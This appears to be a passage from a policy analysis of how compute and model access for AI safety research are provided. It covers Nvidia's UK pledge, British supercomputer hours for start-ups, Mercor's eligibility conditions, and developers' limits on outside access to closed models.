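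Private companies are already offering a lot of computing power. CNA's *Nvidia pledges $250 million to UK AI safety research* reports that Nvidia promised in October 2026 to provide computing worth $50 million a year for five years. One year's share is worth more than the whole Alignment Project. The $250 million is a valuation, and providing the computing may cost Nvidia less. According to Nvidia, most of it will go to the wider British safety research community and the rest to laboratories led by Oxford, University College London and Imperial College London. A young group will need to know who chooses the users and whether companies may apply.

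The British government offered start-ups a million hours on public supercomputers, which would run about 114 processors for a year and would cost $2 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour. That is ample for many interpretability projects. However, Sovereign AI judged applicants partly on their "scaling pathway" and strategic value to Britain, so a group that aimed to publish a free method would have struggled to compete with one that planned to sell a product. A separate allocation for safety research would help such groups more than a preference for young companies would.

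Companies that give away computing or services can set conditions that suit their own business. The AI training firm Mercor has promised $5 million for safety research, including some costs of using AI models, but excludes start-ups that sell AI training data. This is a reasonable way to avoid subsidising a competitor, but it means a young group's eligibility can depend on whether it competes with the sponsor. A public programme could be open to any competent group, though officials would have to choose between applicants if demand exceeded supply.

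Researchers also need a developer's permission to study its closed models, however much computing power they have. OpenAI's fellows receive credits for using its models but have no access to its internal systems. With credits, a researcher can send a model thousands of prompts and record its answers, but she can't examine its internal workings or test it before release. If a developer will admit only three outside teams, a ministry can't get a fourth team admitted by paying for more credits.
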